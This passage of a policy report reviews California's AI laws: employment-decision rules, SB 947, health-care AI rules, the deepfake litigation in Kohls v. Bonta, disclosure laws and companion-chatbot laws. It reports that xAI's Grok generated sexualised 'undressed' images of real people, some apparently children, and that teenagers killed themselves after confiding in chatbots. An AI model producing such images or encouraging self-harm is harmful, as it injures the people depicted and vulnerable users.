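The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations are based on the state's consumer privacy law, which has fully covered job applicants and employees since 2023. That law mostly applies to businesses with revenue above about $26 million or personal data on at least 100,000 Californians. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

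From then on, a business that uses covered software for a significant decision must tell people beforehand what the software is for and how it works, and must generally let them opt out. If they ask, it must also explain the logic behind its decision about them and how it used the software's output. Significant decisions include those on hiring, dismissal, pay, housing, lending, education and health care.

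These duties apply only when the software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. Earlier drafts also covered software that substantially facilitated a human's decision. The 2025 redraft removed that language, along with provisions on targeted advertising and on some monitoring of workers and students. Business groups had complained about costs, a group of legislators said the agency was exceeding its authority, and Newsom urged it to reconsider. The agency's staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90% of the businesses that the earlier draft covered.

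A business cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the business itself first judges whether its reviewers meet that test, and it saves money if they do.

If the retailer's recruiters read only the 96 résumés that pass, the software alone rejects the other 104 people, so the regulations apply. The retailer must notify applicants before it scores them. It does not have to let them opt out if it uses the scorer only to judge their ability to do the job, and if the scorer works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The 0.6 ratio matters here too, because the retailer loses this exception if the scorer breaks civil rights law. The retailer could also avoid offering an opt-out by letting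 applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the result. A rejected woman can ask how the software assessed her, but the retailer does not have to tell her the pass rate for women. If a recruiter properly reviews all 200 résumés, none of these duties applies.

The regulations treat the dismissal similarly. They entitle the worker to notice, an explanation and either an opt-out or a human appeal, but they don't apply if a manager with real authority properly reviews the software's advice.

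The agency also requires risk assessments, which businesses must complete by the end of 2027 for software they already use. These are California's closest equivalent to Bauer-Kahan's impact assessments, but they focus on privacy. Discrimination is one of several harms that a business may consider.

### "No Robo Bosses": SB 7 and SB 947

The privacy rules don't cover a dismissal that a manager has reviewed, but a law that takes effect on July 1, 2027 will regulate the review itself. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton, first tried to pass such a law with SB 7, which Newsom vetoed on October 13, 2025. In the veto message, quoted in Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice*, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most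 innocuous tools" and to overly broad restrictions. He also said the state should first see how well the privacy agency's regulations worked.

The complaint about SB 7's notices was fair, because the bill would have required employers to notify workers about software that affected almost anything at work, including shift schedules, and to list any key parameters known to have a disproportionate effect on its output. McNerney removed the advance notices from SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026". The full texts are in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

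| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To affected workers, usually 30 days ahead, and to job applicants | None |
| List of systems in use | Employer must keep one | None |
| Relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss | Banned | Banned |
| Relying primarily on software | A human reviews the output and gathers any other relevant information | A human must corroborate the decision; otherwise the employer cannot use the output |
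| Customer ratings | Cannot be the only or main input to software used for employment decisions | No rule |
| Worker's data | A copy of the last 12 months, on request | A description, on request |
| Notice after the decision | Required | Required, and must disclose that the employer relied primarily on software |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Once someone shows that software made the decision, the employer must prove it complied or did not rely primarily on the software |

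SB 947 is narrower than SB 7 overall, but tougher in two ways. It bars employers from using software output they cannot corroborate, and it puts much of the burden of proof on them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says no other US state bans dismissal by software alone.

The legislature also narrowed McNerney's bill. As late as June 2026, it would have banned software that predicts workers' behaviour for use in employment decisions, restricted the use of personal data to set pay and let workers sue for damages. Legislators removed all three provisions. They also changed an "independent investigation" by a human to corroboration, which can use the same data as the software. This is a serious weakness because, if the data are wrong, a manager who checks them will rely on the same error.

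SB 7 would have banned software that predicts which workers will exercise their legal rights. SB 947 bans employers from using software to predict this "and take adverse action", a small change in wording that could matter to unions. An employer could probably use software to predict who will join a union without breaking SB 947, as long as it did not act against those workers, although other labour laws might still apply.

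The Assembly committee's analysis gives examples of the harm McNerney had in mind. Software set the pay of nurses who find shifts through an app. Facial recognition led to the suspension of an Uber Eats driver. A software developer in California lost his job because of a computer system error and missed three weeks' pay before people fixed it. The developer's case comes closest to what the signed law covers, because the law does not regulate pay and California generally treats app-based drivers as contractors.

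The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey, which found that 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers and that 20% of those managers let it decide without human input. A survey by a résumé website is weak evidence of how often software fires people. The federation also pointed to injuries and skipped bathroom breaks in Amazon warehouses that used algorithms to set speed quotas. Those harms are serious, but SB 947 does not limit quotas, which California regulates under a 2021 law.

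The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the opposition. Its coalition argued in June that any misstep would expose even the smallest employers to costly litigation, and that the bill could discourage tools that reduce bias. The first argument became much weaker when workers' right to sue for damages was removed. SB 947 does not mention California's Private Attorneys General Act, but employees may still be able to use that act to seek the law's $500 penalties on the state's behalf. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also enforce the law.

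WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes CalChamber's later complaint about "undefined standards". This complaint is stronger because SB 947 does not define "primarily", and most of the bill's duties depend on that word.

Suppose the retailer's software flags a cashier for theft in August 2027. If a manager fires her without looking further, the retailer breaks the law. If the software is the main reason for firing her, a person must corroborate the decision, perhaps by watching the security video. When the retailer tells her she is fired, it must also tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her. If the retailer treats the software as one consideration among several, it doesn't have to do any of this.

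In that last case she may never learn, or even suspect, that software played a part, and the burden of proof helps her only after someone shows that it did. SB 7's advance notice would have told her. Newsom objected to notices, and without them the rest of the law is harder to enforce. A short notice limited to software used for discipline and dismissal would have addressed most of his concern.

SB 947 does not directly regulate hiring decisions, so it mostly doesn't cover the résumé scorer. But it bans using automated systems to violate civil rights laws. If a court found the scorer's disparate impact unlawful after July 2027, the retailer might also face the $500 penalties.

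Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, three months before businesses had to comply with the privacy rules he had wanted to test first. Both the bill's narrower text and political pressure gave him reason to change his mind. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), union leaders had said his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven of them.

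Johnson also spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. Pillion has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy. SB 947 would bar employers from disciplining someone based on such a score alone. A supervisor who listened to the calls might well disagree with the score.

### Health care: who can say no

California already had a stricter rule for health insurance. SB 1120, by Josh Becker, took effect in January 2025 and covers insurers and health plans that use software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity; only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can do that. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software can still sort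 requests, gather records and approve treatment.

SB 1120 allows quick approvals and makes denials slower, which is sensible because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment. But the doctor's review could become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor could not seriously consider a patient's history in that time, so a similar review of medical necessity would probably violate SB 1120. However, the law sets no minimum time and does not require insurers to publish how long their reviewers take. State regulators can inspect the software, but they would also need to check the reviewers' work.

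Many Californians are outside SB 1120's protection. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans. Federal rules also govern most of the private Medicare plans that many older people choose.

AB 3030, which took effect on the same day, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. These messages must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. An email or letter needs the disclaimer at the start, and an online chat must show it throughout. Messages about appointments and bills do not need one.

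AB 3030 does not require an AI warning on messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. There is a good argument for this exemption, since a clinician who checks a message takes responsibility for it, and patients may stop noticing a warning that appears on everything. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone check. But the law does not define how careful the review must be, and a tired doctor with fifty drafts to approve may miss a wrong dose. The patient would then receive the error without a warning that AI had written the message. Clinics could reduce this risk by recording how often their staff correct the drafts, since a doctor who never changes anything may not be reading closely.

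Newsom added to these rules in September 2026. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the new protections let doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in a patient's care. Developers of those tools must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. Newsom vetoed the other two bills on the unions' list, which would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, the labour federation's president, said the work of regulating AI in health care was unfinished.

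## Deepfakes, AI disclosure and companion chatbots

California has several rules about what AI systems show and tell people, including AB 3030's disclaimer on messages to patients. Federal courts have ruled against the state's two laws on election deepfakes. Its laws on sexual deepfakes and performers' likenesses are in a much stronger legal position because they protect specific people from specific harms.

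### Kohls v. Bonta

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title, but Elon Musk reposted the video on X without that label. It gained over 100 million views, according to the appeal brief from Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group. Two days later Newsom wrote that the video "should be illegal".

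Newsom signed two bills on September 17. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's X Corp. later brought their own challenges.

AB 2839 applied to people who made or shared election deepfakes. It covered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not and was "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or chances. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election. Anyone who received such a fake could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it. Parody was legal only with a label saying it had been manipulated.

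AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million California users. They had to give Californians a way to report election deepfakes, answer each report within 36 hours, and within 72 hours remove or label any fake that met the law's definition. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these duties. The law exempted parody without requiring a label, but did not define the term.

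Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, about a month before the presidential election, and the state did not appeal that order. He ruled against both laws in August 2025, on separate grounds.

#### The First Amendment ruling

Mendez found that AB 2839 restricted speech based on its subject and viewpoint. It penalized people for fakes that hurt a candidate but not for fakes that helped one. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, so the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible.

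The state argued that AB 2839 applied only to media that falsely appeared to be a real record, and compared it to laws against fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that fraud requires that someone relied on the lie, and that defamation law lets only the injured person sue. AB 2839 required no actual harm and let almost anyone sue.

The judge accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. The state had pointed to robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that urged New Hampshire voters to stay home. But in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he thought California could have tried narrower measures. It could have banned only false statements about when, where or how to vote, allowed only harmed candidates to sue, or relied on fact-checking, such as the notes that users add to posts on X.

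The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. This was probably the state's best argument, since a defamation suit over a fake released two days before an election will not finish before the vote. But it supports a narrow law against last-minute fakes much better than it supports a 120-day ban.

The requirement to label parody failed too. The label would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. The state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video, even though that video had prompted Newsom to call for a law, so Kohls could hardly have known.

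The order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to share such posts, from state enforcement of AB 2839. Other judges do not have to follow Mendez's reasoning, but anyone else sued under the law would cite it. The same problem has come up elsewhere. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports a September 2026 ruling for a political action committee accused of breaking another new deepfake law.

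#### The Section 230 ruling

Mendez decided the AB 2655 case under Section 230, without reaching the First Amendment. Section 230 is a 1996 federal law under which nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The protection applies if a company runs an interactive online service, the content came from someone else, and the state law would hold the company liable as a publisher. Nobody disputed the first two points. On the third, Mendez held that removing posts is a standard publishing decision and that adding a label is similar to editing. The duty to take reports was also invalid, because it existed to support the removal and labeling duties.

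He also thought compliance would be nearly impossible. A platform would have to know what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, and possibly hundreds of thousands of elected officials, had and had not said. Users post roughly 170 billion times a year on X, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). The law had no penalty for removing too much, so a cautious platform would have deleted any post it was unsure about, including legitimate ones.

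The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on September 19, 2025. It argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice and so does not treat them as publishers. That argument is weak because ordering a company to delete a post overrides its decision to publish it. The state also argues that platforms only have to respond to reports, not monitor posts. This is a better argument, but the law also required platforms to find and remove copies of anything they had already taken down.

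The August 20 judgment, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), protects only X and Rumble. The state then agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service, but the agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit throws out the judgment. Even then, AB 2655 would face the free speech objections that Mendez left undecided. The appeal concerns only AB 2655. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no hearing or ruling as of August 2026.

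### Sexual deepfakes and digital replicas

California's other deepfake laws avoid most of Mendez's objections. They depend on whether the person shown consented, so a judge does not have to guess how a video might affect voters. In most of them, the victim is a real, identifiable person. The First Amendment also does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children.

| Law | What it does | In force |
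|---|---|---|
| AB 602 | Lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of them made and shared without consent | 2020 |
| SB 926 | Makes it a crime to create and distribute a realistic sexual fake that causes the person serious emotional distress | 2025 |
| SB 981 | Requires social media platforms to hide reported sexual deepfakes while they investigate, and remove confirmed ones | 2025 |
| AB 1831 | Extends the crimes covering child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images | 2025 |
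| AB 621 | Raises maximum damages under AB 602 from $150,000 to $250,000, covers those who knowingly help, and lets public prosecutors sue | 2026 |
| AB 2602 | Voids some contract terms that let a company replace a performer with a digital replica | 2025 |
| AB 1836 | Requires an estate's consent to use a dead performer's digital replica | 2025 |

Two of these laws have legal weak points. SB 981 requires platforms to remove user posts, as AB 2655 did, so it is open to the same Section 230 challenge. That risk matters less than it would have a few years ago, because the federal Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. AB 1831 is safest from challenge when it is applied to obscene images or images of identifiable children, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that involved no real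 child and were not necessarily obscene.

#### The Grok investigation

The first big test of these laws came around the end of 2025, when users of X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would undress people in ordinary photographs. Bonta opened an investigation on January 14, 2026. He cited an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok had made between Christmas and New Year, which found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing illegal images. By then, X had announced that it would block Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

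Section 230 should help xAI much less here than it helped X in the election case, because the federal law protects companies only from liability for content that comes from someone else. Users supplied the photographs and requests, but Grok produced the fakes. AB 621 took effect two weeks before Bonta acted and allows public prosecutors to seek up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

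The harder problem for Bonta is the definition of "sexually explicit", which requires nudity or sexual conduct. AB 602 and AB 621 probably do not cover a fake picture of a classmate in a bikini, though it may be humiliating. He would need to use the Unfair Competition Law or a privacy claim for many of the images that caused the outcry.

#### Performers

A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real person's voice or appearance, used as if that person had performed. AB 2602 is mainly about bargaining power. A studio's contract might let it use an actor's replica "for any purpose" in place of work the actor would have done in person. That clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union contract covering replicas. An actor who had either one can still sell those rights.

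AB 1836 covers performers who died within the last 70 years. A producer who uses a digital replica of one in a film or recording without the estate's permission owes at least $10,000. The law exempts news, documentaries, satire and parody. It avoids one of the main defects of AB 2839 by not requiring a label on parody.

### Disclosure: bots, watermarks and training data

SB 1001, in force since July 2019, is California's oldest AI disclosure law. It bans deceiving Californians into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly stating that the account is a bot is enough to comply. The law covers only intentional deception on sites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and it does not require those sites to look for bots. Users are therefore likely to see notices only from companies that already want to obey the law.

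SB 942 covers images, video and audio, but not text. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. AB 853 delayed the law's start from January 2026 to August 2, 2026 and extended it to platforms and cameras.

Someone who makes a picture with a covered system should now have the option to add a visible label. The provider must also embed hidden data identifying the company, the system and the time of creation, as far as technically feasible. Anyone can upload the picture to the provider's free detection tool, which should show whether that provider's system made or altered it. The tool does not have to recognize pictures from other companies' systems, so someone checking a suspicious image might have to try several tools.

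From January 1, 2027, large social media platforms, search engines and messaging services must show users any standard provenance data attached to a file, such as whether AI made it. They may not knowingly remove this data, which many platforms have stripped from uploaded files. Cameras and phones first made for sale in California from 2028 must let their owners record similar data in their photographs.

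This system will do more to help honest users than to stop dishonest ones. Someone planning a fraud can take a screenshot, which removes embedded data (though not every watermark), or use an open model that adds no disclosures, so a picture without a label may still be fake. From 2027, AB 853 will make such open models harder to get by barring sites that host AI models from knowingly offering systems that omit the required disclosures, but people who already have a copy can keep using it. The camera rule may be more useful in the long run, because photographers and news organizations have good reason to preserve proof that their pictures are genuine.

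#### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). This requirement is separate from SB 53's safety disclosures and applies to both small and large developers. Users have to look for the summary on the company's website because the chatbot itself doesn't show it.

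xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In early March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a company that wants a law suspended before trial must normally show that it will probably win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

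PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract. To show that a summary of its data would reveal valuable secrets, xAI has to say something about what those secrets are, though it could do so in sealed documents. The law's vagueness also hurts xAI's case. If a broad description of the data is enough to comply, competitors probably wouldn't learn much from it, but neither would the public.

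xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit was still receiving briefs after July 22, when the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be more lenient with laws that require accurate information about a commercial product. That approach would help many of California's other disclosure laws, including SB 942. It would not have saved AB 2839's label, which applied to political comedy.

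### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is built to give human-like social interaction and sustain a relationship with its user. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from the San Diego area, wrote SB 243 after the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Megan Garcia campaigned for the bill. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026.

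Companies that run these chatbots must:

- say clearly that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- have a published protocol to stop it producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person;
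- take reasonable measures to stop it from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companion chatbot operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This is an advantage over most of California's AI laws, because a family does not have to wait for the attorney general to act.

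The protections for children depend on the company knowing that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to ask. Another law, AB 1043, should reduce this problem from January 2027. It will require operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age range to apps, and a company whose app receives it can no longer claim not to know that a user is a child. The range will be based on the age entered when the device was set up, so a child who lies, or who borrows a parent's phone, will still look like an adult.

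#### The AB 1064 veto

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, and engaging in sexual conversations.

Newsom supported the aim but wrote that restrictions this broad might unintentionally ban minors from using the products. He also thought teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely. His first objection was reasonable, because developers can make harmful answers rare but nobody can currently guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot will never give one. After years of news reports, almost any failure is also foreseeable. Supporters could answer that a company should not sell children a product it cannot make safe. Requiring strong, independently tested precautions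 would have met much of that concern without requiring companies to prevent every harmful answer.

#### The ballot measure and SB 1119

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, responded to the veto by proposing a ballot measure for November 2026. OpenAI filed a competing one. In January 2026 the two organizations backed a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and limited chatbots' ability to foster emotional dependence.

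The alliance was odd because OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Critics suspected the company of trying to write its own rules. The ballot measure made that worry more serious because California's legislature generally cannot amend a voter-approved law unless the measure itself allows it. The measure did not go to voters, and its backers turned to the legislature instead.

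Newsom had offered in his veto message to work with legislators on a 2026 bill building on SB 243. He signed SB 1119, which adds to the state's rules for companion chatbots, on September 10, 2026.
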